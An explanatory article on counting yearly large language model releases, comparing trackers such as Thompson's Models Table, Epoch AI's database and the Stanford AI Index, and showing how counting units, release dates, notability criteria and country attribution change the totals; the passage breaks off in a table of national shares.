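# How many large language models are released each year

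## What counts as one model and one release

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network with many parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict and generate language. No official register of LLMs exists, so every figure for how many are released in a year comes from someone counting the entries in a tracker, a list or database of AI models that someone else maintains.

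Counts for 2024 differ widely. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 61 notable AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026* raised the 2024 count to 98 because the database behind both reports had grown. The *Models Table*, which the analyst Alan D. Thompson publishes on LifeArchitect.ai, has about 250 entries for 2024.

Part of this gap is deliberate, since Stanford HAI reports only models that pass a test of importance and Thompson sets no such test. But two people using the same test could still reach different totals if they disagreed on what one model is, what has to happen before it counts, or which date to give it.

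### The trackers

Thompson (2026) compiles the Models Table by hand, adding each model on the day it launches, and puts the total at more than 800. Many laboratories no longer disclose how many parameters their models have or how much text they trained them on, so the work is largely making informed guesses at these figures. Thompson's charts of language models go back to 2020, and a paid edition of the table is available to companies, universities and government bodies.

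Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built its database for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 report on the amount of computation used to train models. The institute has since expanded the database, which now includes models from as far back as 1950. By late November 2026, it had recorded 3,731 models and marked 1,128 of them as notable for their citations, cost, use, performance or historical importance.

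Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) now publishes the AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI that began in 2017. The report counts notable models using a snapshot of Epoch AI's database from a single day. Some editions have also used Ecosystem Graphs, a separate Stanford list of foundation models (large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks).

Epoch AI and Stanford HAI count notable models, which can include image, game-playing and biological models as well as language models. Thompson's Models Table is closer to a list of language models alone, but it also includes ESM3, a model of proteins, and TimesFM, which forecasts series of numbers.

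### Families, versions, sizes and copies

Each row in a tracker, called an entry, may represent a model family, which is a set of related models that a developer releases under one name in several sizes or versions. An entry may also represent a single version, a single size, or a copy that another company has fine-tuned (altered by further training).

Llama 4 can be counted as one family, two downloadable models or three named models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on 5 April, announced two models for download: Scout, with 109 billion parameters, and Maverick, with 400 billion. It also previewed Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. Thompson gives Llama 4 three entries. Similarly, when Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon, it joined Hydrogen, Argon and Carbon in what Willison (2026) treats as a single line-up. A tracker could reasonably record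 Gemini 4 as one model or four.

Versions are harder to count, because developers change both the model and the way they package it. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and its largest model had 235 billion parameters. According to documentation from Alibaba's Qwen team, users could switch that model between a "thinking" mode for complex problems and a faster mode for ordinary conversation. In July Alibaba dropped the combined design and released two new models of the same size, one for each mode. ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* quotes the company's explanation that training the two kinds separately would give the best quality. Thompson lists both new models alongside the April original. The July models performed better and accepted longer inputs, but if Alibaba had kept the switch, the same work would probably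 have added one entry instead of two.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also has three 2024 entries in the Models Table: o1-preview from September, o1 from early December, and a version named for its date, 17 December. Thompson estimates that each has 200 billion parameters. A count by family would include o1 only once for the year.

Some companies release models adapted from another company's. Perplexity, an AI search company, took DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had released for download in January 2025, and trained it further to answer questions on politically sensitive subjects that the original avoided. The result, R1 1776, has its own row in the Models Table under Perplexity's name, with the same 685 billion parameters as DeepSeek's model. Microsoft's reworking of DeepSeek-R1, MAI-DS-R1, also has a row. Whether these should count depends on the purpose. They are new options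 for someone choosing a model to use, but including them would overstate how many organisations can train a large model from scratch. Epoch AI also includes fine-tuned models, but it has a field for the base model, which it has filled in for 709 of its 3,731 records, so users can exclude them. The public Models Table has no equivalent column.

When a model family has several sizes, or a developer has saved several stages of one training run, Epoch AI's database "preferentially includes the version that used the most compute". It can also include other versions that are notable in their own right. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and the version that used the most doesn't always have the most parameters. Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter model, for example, activates only about 22 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). The family's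 32-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters for every token, so it would have needed more compute to train on the same amount of text.

Thompson's practice is harder to work out, because neither the Models Table's data dictionary, which defines its columns, nor Thompson's page on methods explains when a size gets its own row. The table has rows for the largest and smallest of the eight Qwen3 sizes released in April 2025. Other trackers divide models much more finely. LLMReference's *The LLM market, this week* (2026) counted 147 launches in the 30 days ending in early November 2026, and it listed two sizes of one Japanese translation model as separate launches on the same day. If that month were typical, the yearly total would be around 1,800.

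### Announcement or access

Strictly, a release is the point at which people outside the developer can use a model, but a model often becomes available in stages. The developer may announce it, let a few testers try it, sell access through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model), or publish the weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to download. Developers announce some models but never make them available.

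Thompson sorts the Models Table by a field called "Announced", which holds a month and a year. A separate field, "Public?", records access and has three values. Green means the public can access the model by download, API or test page. Yellow means the developer has shown only a video or a scripted demonstration. Red means the laboratory has never released the model. Red models still have rows, so a count of rows by year includes models that nobody outside the laboratory could use.

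Scout and Maverick fit the green category from the day Meta announced them, but Behemoth never did. In May 2025, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the launch had slipped from June to the "fall or later" after engineers struggled to improve the model substantially. By July, Analytics India Magazine was reporting that the teams working on it had stopped running tests and that a release was unlikely soon. *Llama 4* (Lockwood) describes it as aborted because of poor performance. Behemoth belongs under red by Thompson's definitions, but it remains one of the entries for 2025.

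Epoch AI and Stanford HAI also count unreleased models. The 2025 AI Index gives the example of the 98-billion-parameter version of ESM3, which it counts among the notable models of 2024 although only the developer and selected partners could use it. Thompson lists it too. In the Index's breakdown by type of access, 10 of the 61 models were unreleased and 2 had unclear access. The public could definitely use the other 49 in some way, but could download the weights of only 24, some of them under restrictions on use. A researcher who counted only downloadable models would therefore report 24 models instead of Stanford HAI's 61.

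One reason to include unreleased models is that they are evidence of what laboratories can build, which Epoch AI needs for its work on training trends. They are much less useful for judging how much choice users have.

### Which date to use

A model's preview, paper and general availability can each have a different date. Epoch AI's "publication date" may be the date of publication, announcement or release. Epoch AI enters the 15th if only the month is known, and 1 July if only the year is known. These conventions can distort a monthly chart but do not change the yearly totals.

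The choice of release date usually matters little. For two of the July models, the dates given by Qwen and by Willison (2025), in *Wednesday, 30th July 2025*, differ by one day. But the gap can be much longer. Thompson dates DeepSeek-V4-Pro to April 2026, when a preview appeared, while Evertune's *AI Model Tracker* lists its official release on 12 August, after a preview of nearly four months. Both dates fall in 2026, so the choice doesn't change a yearly count as long as the model is counted only once. If a preview of that length had begun in October, the official release would have fallen in the following year, and the choice of date would have determined which year's count included the model.

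OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, when only selected testers could apply to use it, and released it to the public in April 2025. A tracker would put o3 in 2024 if it dates models by announcement, or in 2025 if it dates them by public access. Thompson counts it in both years, as "o3-preview" and "o3", which is defensible because the model OpenAI released was not identical to the one it had shown in December.

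### A worked example: Qwen3 from April to July 2025

Alibaba's Qwen3 releases from 29 April to 30 July 2025 show how the choice of counting unit alone changes the count. The family first appeared in April, in eight sizes. By Willison's dates, five more models followed between 21 and 30 July: thinking and non-thinking versions of the 235-billion-parameter model, the same pair at 30 billion parameters, and Qwen3-Coder, a programming model with 480 billion parameters.

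| Unit of counting | 29 April | 21–30 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New family | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each size and mode separately | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Entries in the *Models Table* | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In the version count, the July update is one version and Qwen3-Coder is another. Counting the thinking and non-thinking models separately would raise the total to four. Epoch AI prefers the version with the most compute, which suggests a single entry for the April launch, plus any other size that was notable in its own right.

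The unit also affects whether releases appear to rise or fall. Between the April launch and those ten days in July, Qwen3 releases fell from eight to five if each size and mode counts separately, but rose from one to two if each version counts once, and from two to three in Thompson's table.

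## Counts from broad lists of models

A broad list includes models whether or not they are influential, costly or the best at a task. One such list, Thompson's Models Table, goes back to 2017. The yearly figures below come from counting the names in the text list on the *Models Table* page as of 5 June 2026, when the list had 871 dated entries.

| Year | Entries | Change from previous year | Entries per month |
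|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | – | 0.2 |
| 2018 | 4 | +100% | 0.3 |
| 2019 | 4 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 2020 | 5 | +25% | 0.4 |
| 2021 | 25 | +400% | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 59 | +136% | 4.9 |
| 2023 | 149 | +153% | 12.4 |
| 2024 | 254 | +70% | 21.2 |
| 2025 | 237 | −7% | 19.8 |
| 2026, to 5 June | 132 | – | about 26 |

Entries rose about fiftyfold between 2020 and 2024, levelled off in 2025, and picked up again in early 2026. Even if the pace stayed at 26 a month, the 2026 total would pass the 2024 figure by late October.

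Thompson's own figures suggest a faster pace. In May, Thompson's newsletter *The Memo* (2026) reported a record for April of one major model every 22 hours, or about 33 in the month. The text list, which is in date order, roughly matches this, with 29 entries from Arcee AI's Trinity-Large-Thinking through DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Thompson dates to April. On 29 July, *The Memo* (Thompson, 2026) reported another record of about one model every 18 hours, which would make about 41 for the month. By then the table had about 950 entries, roughly 80 more than the text list had eight weeks earlier.

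These are record months, so multiplying them by twelve would overstate the year. Thompson also describes the gap between major releases as shrinking from months in 2017–2021 to roughly a day in 2024–2026. The list's yearly averages changed less, from one entry every 15 days for 2021 to one every 35 hours for 2024 and one every 37 hours for 2025.

### Gaps in the earlier years

The fiftyfold rise starts from only five entries, so a few missing models can change it a lot. An earlier copy of the *Models Table* page, whose list ends in March 2026, has three entries for 2020. By June the list also included Google's BIGBIRD-ETC and American Express's Transformer++ for that year. These two additions reduced the rise between 2020 and 2024 from 76-fold to 51-fold, even though the 2024 total had also grown.

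Coverage of those years looks thin. The entries for 2017 to 2019 predate Thompson's charts, so they are probably models that still seemed important some time later, such as BERT and GPT-2. The 25 entries for 2021 also omit two large models described in Thompson's *Inside language models (2020–2026 archive)* (2026): PanGu Alpha, which Huawei and others launched that April, and Wudao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence launched that June.

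But gaps in the list are unlikely to account for the whole rise. If Thompson had missed four out of every five suitable models in 2020, the true figure would be 25, and the number would still have grown tenfold by 2024.

The counts for recent years are also changing. Between the March and June copies, the count for 2024 rose from 227 to 254, and the count for 2025 rose from 222 to 237, with Llama 4 Scout among the additions. Thompson may have already had some of these models in the main spreadsheet and only updated the text list later. Either way, the 2025 total is only 17 below the 2024 total, which grew by 27 between the two copies, so the apparent fall in 2025 is too small to treat as a real decline.

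The 70% rise from 2023 to 2024 is uncertain for a different reason. The yearly count leaves out more than 100 Chinese models that the page lists without dates, in a separate list below the dated one. Some of them also appear in the dated list, and others, including ChatGLM and the legal model ChatLaw, came out in 2023. If most of the rest did too, the 2023 total would be close to the 2024 total.

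### What the Models Table admits

Neither the table's page nor Thompson's methods page gives a rule for which models are included, but Epoch AI requires reliable documentation, a component that learns, and evidence that someone trained the model, according to its *Inclusion* page.

Thompson calls the entries "major model highlights", which suggests a personal selection. The selection could have become stricter or looser over the years, and readers could not tell from the totals alone. One person compiling a table by hand might also reach a limit on how many models they can add, so the count could level off even if releases kept rising. Such a limit is less likely to explain the 2025 count, because Thompson evidently managed to add many more than 20 models a month when the pace rose in 2026.

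Some entries are neither large nor language models. Besides the protein and forecasting models mentioned earlier, the table includes:

- Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, which control robots or help them plan
- the University of Cambridge's MACE-MP-0, which simulates how atoms interact and has fewer than 5 million parameters
- Waymo's MotionLM, which predicts how vehicles and pedestrians will move
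- the Arc Institute's Evo 2, which works with DNA sequences
- Stanford's SleepFM, which analyses recordings of people sleeping

In a rough sort by name, about 15 of the 237 entries for 2025 (6%) are not language models. A strict count of LLMs would exclude them, lowering that year's total to around 220.

How finely Thompson divides families probably matters more. The 2026 list has ten entries with Qwen in the name, covering four version numbers (3, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7). Counting each version number once would remove six entries from a single developer. The two entries for 2017 are also versions of one model, the "base" and "big" sizes of Google's original Transformer, the design on which most later LLMs build, so a count by family would give one model for that year.

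### Foundation models in Ecosystem Graphs

The other broad series comes from Ecosystem Graphs, the Stanford list of foundation models, which began in 2023 and also tracks datasets and applications. The Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) used it to count foundation models from 2019 to 2023.

| Year | Ecosystem Graphs | *Models Table* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |
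| 2020 | 2 | 5 |
| 2021 | 27 | 25 |
| 2022 | 72 | 59 |
| 2023 | 149 | 149 |

Both series reach 149 in 2023 by coincidence. The lists contain different models. For that year, Ecosystem Graphs has seven from OpenAI and three from Adobe, while the Models Table has three from OpenAI and none from Adobe. Foundation models can generate images or perform other tasks that don't involve language, so neither total can be taken as a count of LLMs alone.

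Both series show very few models before 2021 and more than a doubling between 2022 and 2023. But they may share some weaknesses. Ecosystem Graphs started in 2023, so its maintainers had to fill in the earlier years, and the Stanford AI Index warns that it may undercount models from countries such as China and South Korea.

Epoch AI's database isn't a fully independent check on either list, because its staff found models to include through both Ecosystem Graphs and Thompson's table, according to its *Acknowledgements*. A model that one compiler notices is therefore more likely to appear in another tracker, and all the counts can miss the same models.

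Ecosystem Graphs also sorts models by who can use them. Open models, such as Meta's Llama 2, have weights that anyone can download. Limited models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, are available through an API or another restricted route. Models with no access, such as Google's PaLM-E, are available only to their developers.

| Type of access | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 32 | 98 | +66 |
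| Limited | 12 | 23 | +11 |
| No access | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 149 | +77 |

The AI Index counts 149 foundation models as "released" in 2023, 77 more than in 2022. Open models account for 66 of the increase, while the number available to no one outside the developer stayed at 28. If a release requires outside access, the 2023 total is 121, up from 44 in 2022, and the growth is 2.75-fold instead of about 2.1-fold.

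The 149 figure has led to two misreadings. The first is in the introduction to the 2024 AI Index, which describes the models as large language models. A reader who sees only that passage could take 149 to be the number of LLMs released in 2023, and Thompson's table, which has the same total, would seem to confirm it.

The second appeared in the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an online education company. It compared the 149 models of 2023 with 32 for 2022 and 9 for 2021, but those earlier figures count only open models. The correct totals are 72 for 2022 and 27 for 2021. The mistake makes the number of foundation models appear to grow almost fivefold in 2023, when it roughly doubled.

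There is no directly comparable figure for 2024. The 2025 AI Index reports types of access only for its 61 notable models. Plotting 149 and 61 on the same chart would show a steep fall in 2024 that came entirely from switching lists.

### Uploads to Hugging Face

The widest count includes everything people upload to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Companies publish major open models there, but anyone with an account can add a model. According to the 2026 AI Index, uploads have tripled since 2023.

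Thompson put the worldwide number of text-generation models at about 390,000 in July 2026, which gives a rough idea of the current scale for language models. Thompson doesn't say where the figure comes from, although Hugging Face also uses the label "text-generation". The figure is a running total, so it can't be compared with yearly figures such as 254 or 237. The Models Table's 950 or so entries would be about one in every 410 of these models.

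Very few of the 390,000 models are likely to have been trained from scratch. Training a capable LLM takes a great deal of data and computing power, while adapting an existing one can take little of either. A common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

An LLM stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces one of these matrices, W, with W + BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness, or rank, of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. The user trains only B and A, and can upload them as a small file called an adapter. The adapter does nothing without the original model,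 but it has its own page on Hugging Face, so a simple count includes it as another model.

Other uploads contain the same model in a different form. Users often compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely, so that it will run on a laptop or a cheaper graphics card. They may upload several versions with different levels of compression, or convert the files for another program. Some users combine the parameters of two existing models. A popular release can lead to many uploads, and the original developer may have had no part in any of them.

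Many uploads also have few users or none. A list of new models on Hugging Face from 22 August 2026 includes an adapter for Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and another adapter whose name looks automatically generated. Neither had any downloads at the time. A third upload, LuminoLex-1.5B-think, had 97. These are only a few examples, and new uploads have had little time to attract users, but they show that an upload can be counted even if nobody has downloaded it.

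Upload counts help measure how many people publish and adapt models. They are a poor guide to how many LLMs developers create, because the total could triple even if nobody trained a new model from scratch.

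## Counts of notable models and how they are revised

Stanford HAI's AI Index takes its yearly totals of notable models from Epoch AI's database. These totals can change so much between editions that a rise becomes a fall.

### The tests of notability

According to Epoch AI's documentation, a model is notable if it meets any one of six criteria:

- it has more than 5,000 citations
- its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
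- more than a million people use it each month
- it was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest, usually shown by a top score on a recognised benchmark (a standard test)
- it has an equivalent level of historical significance
- Epoch AI's staff judge it to be at least as notable as models that meet the other criteria

A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, if at least three research groups have submitted ten or more results between them, or if a reputable peer-reviewed venue published it. Staff can also accept other evidence. GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, qualified through a comparison with other models on a weather database. Early neural networks that performed worse than rival methods but influenced later work can qualify under the historical test. Staff might use their discretion to include a model that isn't the best at a task but performs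 best for its cost.

None of the criteria requires a model to be a language model. In June 2026, 1,801 of the 3,545 models in Epoch AI's full database, about half, were language models from 2018 or later, though the share among notable models may differ.

The criteria have also changed. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no training-cost criterion. The citation threshold was still 1,000 in May 2025, according to a note in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), so Epoch AI must have raised it in the following year. Its *Changelog* doesn't record the change, and its main data page still gave the old figure after the documentation had adopted the new one.

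### Yearly totals in three editions

The table shows the totals in the last two editions of the Stanford AI Index and the 2024 edition's figure for 2023. That figure is the sum of the index's counts for industry (51), academia (15), collaborations between the two (21) and government (2).

| Year of release | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change between last two editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
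| 2016 | | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| 2017 | | 58 | 55 | −3 |
| 2018 | | 51 | 37 | −14 |
| 2019 | | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| 2020 | | 54 | 50 | −4 |
| 2021 | | 75 | 78 | +3 |
| 2022 | | 86 | 91 | +5 |
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 | +14 |
| 2024 | | 61 | 98 | +37 |
| 2025 | | | 95 | |

The counts first printed for the newest year in each edition were 89, 61 and 95, a fall of 31% followed by a rise of 56%. The 2026 edition lists 119, 98 and 95 for the same three years, which is a fall of 18% followed by a slight fall of 3% in 2025 instead of a strong recovery.

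The latest snapshot applies one version of the list to every year, but Epoch AI has had longer to add models from older years. Stanford HAI took the snapshot on 12 February 2026, six weeks after the end of 2025 and more than 13 months after the end of 2024. The counts first printed for each year date from a similar time after that year ended. The 2025 edition's snapshot dates from 17 March 2025, 11 weeks after the end of 2024. But Epoch AI may have searched more thoroughly, or applied different criteria, by the next snapshot.

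Stanford HAI's statement that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024 is based on a difference of three models. The 2024 total had just grown by 37, and four late additions to the 2025 total would reverse the comparison if the 2024 total stayed the same.

Epoch AI has probably made at least that many. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student's analysis of the institute's public files, found 981 notable models in March 2026. By late November the total was 1,128. If notable models came out at the 2025 pace, fewer than 90 of the 147 added models would date from 2026 and about 60 from earlier years. But some of those 60 would belong to 2024, so this doesn't settle which year had more models.

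### Why the totals change

One cause is delay. Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Malik's tally of the whole database, including models that aren't notable, has 520 models for 2023, 946 for 2024 and only 538 for 2025. Thompson's list has just 7% fewer models for 2025 than for 2024, so the 43% drop in Epoch AI's database is probably due largely to models that staff had not yet entered.

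Other models are in the database from the start but become notable later. A paper can take years to collect thousands of citations, and a new product needs time to reach a million users, while an expensive model can qualify on the day it comes out. The first count for any year is therefore likely to favour large commercial models over academic work. The March 2025 snapshot had no notable models from academia alone for 2024, and Stanford HAI cautioned that important academic papers may take years to gain recognition.

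The total for 2016 to 2020 fell by 26 models between the two editions, while the total for 2021 to 2024 rose by 59. Late additions can't explain the fall, but the higher citation threshold might be one reason for it. A 2018 model with 3,000 citations would have qualified under the old rule but would need to meet another criterion under the new one. Few models from 2016 to 2020 cost over $1 million to train or had a million users, so citations probably mattered more for them.

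This is only an inference, and the pattern doesn't fit it especially well. A higher bar should have affected neighbouring years about equally, but 2018 lost 14 models while 2017 lost three and 2019 lost four. It is unclear whether Epoch AI had raised the bar by February 2026, and staff may have corrected dates or removed duplicates instead. The yearly totals also come from Stanford HAI's charts of how developers release their models, which can omit models that Epoch AI hasn't classified by type of access.

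### Was there a real decline in 2024?

The total number of notable models for 2024 came out at 61, down from 105 for 2023. Stanford HAI suggested that the drop might reflect larger training runs, more complex technology and the growing difficulty of developing new approaches. It added that Epoch AI might be missing models from countries that receive less coverage.

The suggested causes are plausible, since a company that puts most of its computing power into one enormous training run has less left for others, but they can't account for models that developers released in 2024 and Epoch AI listed later. The 2025 edition showed a fall of 44 models between 2023 and 2024, which Stanford HAI was trying to explain. The 2026 edition put the same fall at 21, about half as many.

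The breakdown by developer type also suggests that models take time to be recognised as notable. In the March 2025 snapshot, models from industry alone fell from about 63 in 2023 to 55 in 2024, while all other models fell from about 42 to six. A delay in citations could explain the steeper fall outside industry, but so could rising costs that shut universities out, and Stanford HAI's figures don't separate the two.

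Epoch AI found a similar dip in the yearly number of notable models with known training compute, which had fallen slightly since 2021. In its May 2025 report on compute thresholds, Epoch attributes this mostly to gaps in the data. A snapshot from a year earlier also showed a decline, but it began in an earlier year. If developers had really started producing fewer notable models in a particular year, both snapshots should show the decline starting then. Part of the dip in this series is also due to leading developers now publishing fewer details from which to estimate compute.

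Some of the decline may still be real, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The last two editions of the AI Index both show the highest total for 2023, and the second added 14 models to that year. The 2024 total would need another 21 models to match it, even if no more were added to 2023.

### How the form of a rule shapes its trend

A count can also rise because of the rule for which models it includes. Besides tracking notable models, Epoch AI labels a model "large-scale" if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training), and "frontier" if it was among the ten models with the most training compute when it came out.

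The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can grow even if developers train the same number of models every year. Suppose they train five a year. The largest uses four times as much compute as the second, which uses four times as much as the third, and so on, and each model uses four times as much as its counterpart from the year before. If the largest model in the first year just reaches the threshold, one model qualifies that year, two the next year, and all five by the fifth year.

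A top-10 rule has no such built-in rise. New models are larger, but so are the ones they have to beat, so once the pattern is established the same number qualify each year. The count can still vary, and it can exceed ten in a year if compute grows quickly enough for new models to keep pushing one another out of the top 10.

To pass Epoch AI's cost test for notable models, a model must cost at least $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model, whichever is higher. The minimum therefore stays at $1 million until the most expensive model costs more than $100 million. The Stanford AI Index estimated the compute cost of two 2023 models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $78 million and $191 million respectively. On those figures, Gemini Ultra would have raised the minimum to about $1.9 million. The highest cost in Malik's copy of the data is $388 million, which puts the minimum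 at about $3.9 million.

This makes the count under the cost test less likely to grow than under a fixed threshold, but more likely to grow than under a top-10 rule. Rising costs at the top no longer add models by themselves. But any number of developers can spend 1% as much as the leader, so the count can grow as more companies enter the field.

### Counts above a fixed amount of compute

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) shows the effect of a fixed compute threshold in Epoch AI's own data. It counts 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and published by the end of March 2024. The first two were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, game-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017. Developers published none in 2018 or 2019, 21 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. The article gives both 2 and 11 as the figure for 2020.

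The large-scale count thus doubled between 2022 and 2023, while the notable count in the 2026 AI Index rose by 31%. The large-scale list is closer to a count of LLMs, since 69 of its 81 models were language models, but it leaves out many important models. Rahman and colleagues found another 86 that might have met the threshold, including Claude 3, whose developers hadn't published enough information to confirm it.

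By May 2025, Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, of which 156 were notable. In Malik's March 2026 files, the large-scale list had 491 models, of which only 157 were also on the notable list. The notable share of large-scale models had fallen from about half to about a third. A model above 10^23 FLOP was at the leading edge in 2017, but is now fairly ordinary.

These running totals include older models found late, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the number released in between. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026) charts Epoch AI's data by year and by field. It counts a model once in each field the model works in, so adding the fields together would overstate the total. Its 2026 figures stop at 7 March.

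At higher thresholds, the counts are smaller and the estimates are less certain. Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in a list that runs to about mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. The EU's AI Act uses this threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Where developers didn't report enough detail, Epoch AI often estimated a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

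Epoch AI has also projected how many notable models will pass 10^26 FLOP. The first to do so in its data was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. The projection counts models built on the same original training run as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as a single model.

| By the start of | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP (median projection) |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 |
| 2027 | about 30 |
| 2028 | 80 |
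| 2030 | 235 |

Projections for 2030 range from 61 if investment levels off to 528 if it booms. When Epoch AI tested the method on past data, its two-year predictions of yearly counts were off by five models on average, and its five-year predictions by 8.5.

Most of the projected rise comes from models getting larger. In the median projection, the number of notable models with known compute grows by 18% a year, nearly doubling in four years. Over the same period, compute for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be at the frontier in 2025 but only average by 2030.

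### Counts and capability

Counting the models that pass a fixed threshold or appear on a list of notable models does not measure how much AI has improved. Stanford HAI reports that the number of notable models fell slightly in 2025 while training compute continued to rise. Compute is a rough guide to capability, because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks.

Developers also learn to get more from the same compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Combined with the 4.6-fold yearly growth in the largest training runs, this multiplies the effective compute of the leading models by roughly 8 to 24 a year. The count of notable models, by contrast, changed by 3% in 2025. An 8-fold increase in effective compute doesn't make a model eight times as capable, but the count reflects little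 of the improvement in the models themselves.

Small models have improved too. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, but Stanford HAI reports that the two get comparable results on several benchmarks. It attributes Olmo's results to more careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

Progress could lower the number of notable models. A model needs only one record to pass the performance test, and it counts once however many records it sets. If five specialised models each become the best at a different task, all five are notable. A general-purpose model that then beats them all adds only one to that year's count, although it is the greater advance.

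## Which organisations and countries the models come from

National totals depend on how a tracker decides where a model comes from. Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works for an institution based there. A model with authors at institutions in three countries can count three times in the national figures, but only once in the world total.

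### Rules for crediting a country

Stanford HAI's data come from Epoch AI, whose database records the country of the organisation that developed each model. Epoch AI also charts large-scale models by the country of the developer's headquarters, but warns that this method may understate the work of staff in other countries. In a separate study of training compute in China, Epoch AI counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters there. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns systems to countries by the location of the authors' primary organisation.

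Suppose an American company and a Chinese university develop a model together. These rules would credit it as follows:

| Count | Country credited |
|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, notable models | United States and China |
| Epoch AI, large-scale models by country | Neither (the model is "Multinational") |
| Epoch AI, study of compute in China | China |
| Our World in Data, large-scale models | Whichever country the primary organisation is in |

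Stanford HAI's rule is hard to apply when a company announces a model without listing authors, and the report doesn't explain how it handles these cases. Epoch AI records a country for 3,640 of its 3,731 models but authors for only 2,713. The country for at least 927 models must therefore come from something other than a recorded list of authors, most likely the developer's location.

The British figures suggest that Stanford HAI also assigns models to countries more by company than by author. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the United Kingdom should get credit for its papers. But Stanford HAI gives the UK only one notable model for 2025, when Google had 12. For 2024, it counts three models for the whole of Europe, all of them French. Stanford HAI lists DeepMind's work under Google in its figures by organisation, and it seems to have credited most or all of that work to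 the United States.

### Notable models by country

The table shows the figures that Stanford HAI first printed for each year, with each country's share of that year's notable models.

| Year | United States | China | All notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 61 (69%) | 15 (17%) | 89 |
| 2024 | 40 (66%) | 15 (25%) | 61 |
| 2025 | 50 (53%) | 30 (32%) | 95 |

South Korea came third in 2025 with five models, up from one in the first count for 2024. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK had one each.

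On these figures, China's output doubled in 2025 and that of the United States rose by a quarter. But the 2026 edition, which contains the 2025 figures, reports that new models "declined year over year across all major geographic areas". Both can be true only if Epoch AI has since added many models to the two countries' 2024 counts, as it did to the world total.

If the sentence is right, the revised 2024 figures must be at least 51 for the United States and 31 for China. That would add at least 11 American and 16 Chinese models to the first count, more than doubling China's total. The two countries' declines in 2025 would have been small, because the world total fell only from 98 to 95. If no other country's count rose and no model was counted twice, the revised 2024 figure would be 51 or 52 for the United States and 31 or 32 for China.

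This inference rests on a single sentence in the 2026 edition. That edition plots national figures for earlier years on a chart but prints numbers only for 2025. The 2025 edition has a very similar sentence about the fall in 2024, so the 2026 sentence could be left over from it and never checked against the new data.

The figures for individual developers give some reason to doubt that Epoch AI added 16 or more Chinese models to 2024. Alibaba was the leading Chinese developer in the first count for that year. Its total for 2014 to 2024 was 14 in the 2025 edition, and it is still 14 in the 2026 edition after the 11 models from 2025 are subtracted. Tsinghua University's total for those years also stayed the same, at 22. If Epoch AI did add that many models, nearly all of them must have come from other developers, unless it also removed older Alibaba and Tsinghua models.

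Thompson's *Models Table* suggests that the number of Chinese models released each year rose between 2024 and 2025. A rough sort of its June 2026 text list by headquarters gives about 57 Chinese entries for 2024 and 81 for 2025. However, Thompson keeps more than 100 other Chinese models in a separate list without dates, and the rise would disappear if about 24 more of them came from 2024 than from 2025.

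It is unclear whether China released more notable models in 2025 than in 2024, because the counts of 15 for 2024 and 30 for 2025 come from different snapshots.

For 2025 alone, the two trackers give similar national shares:

| Headquarters or credited country, 2025 | Notable models | *Models Table* entries |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 (53%) | 122 (51%) |
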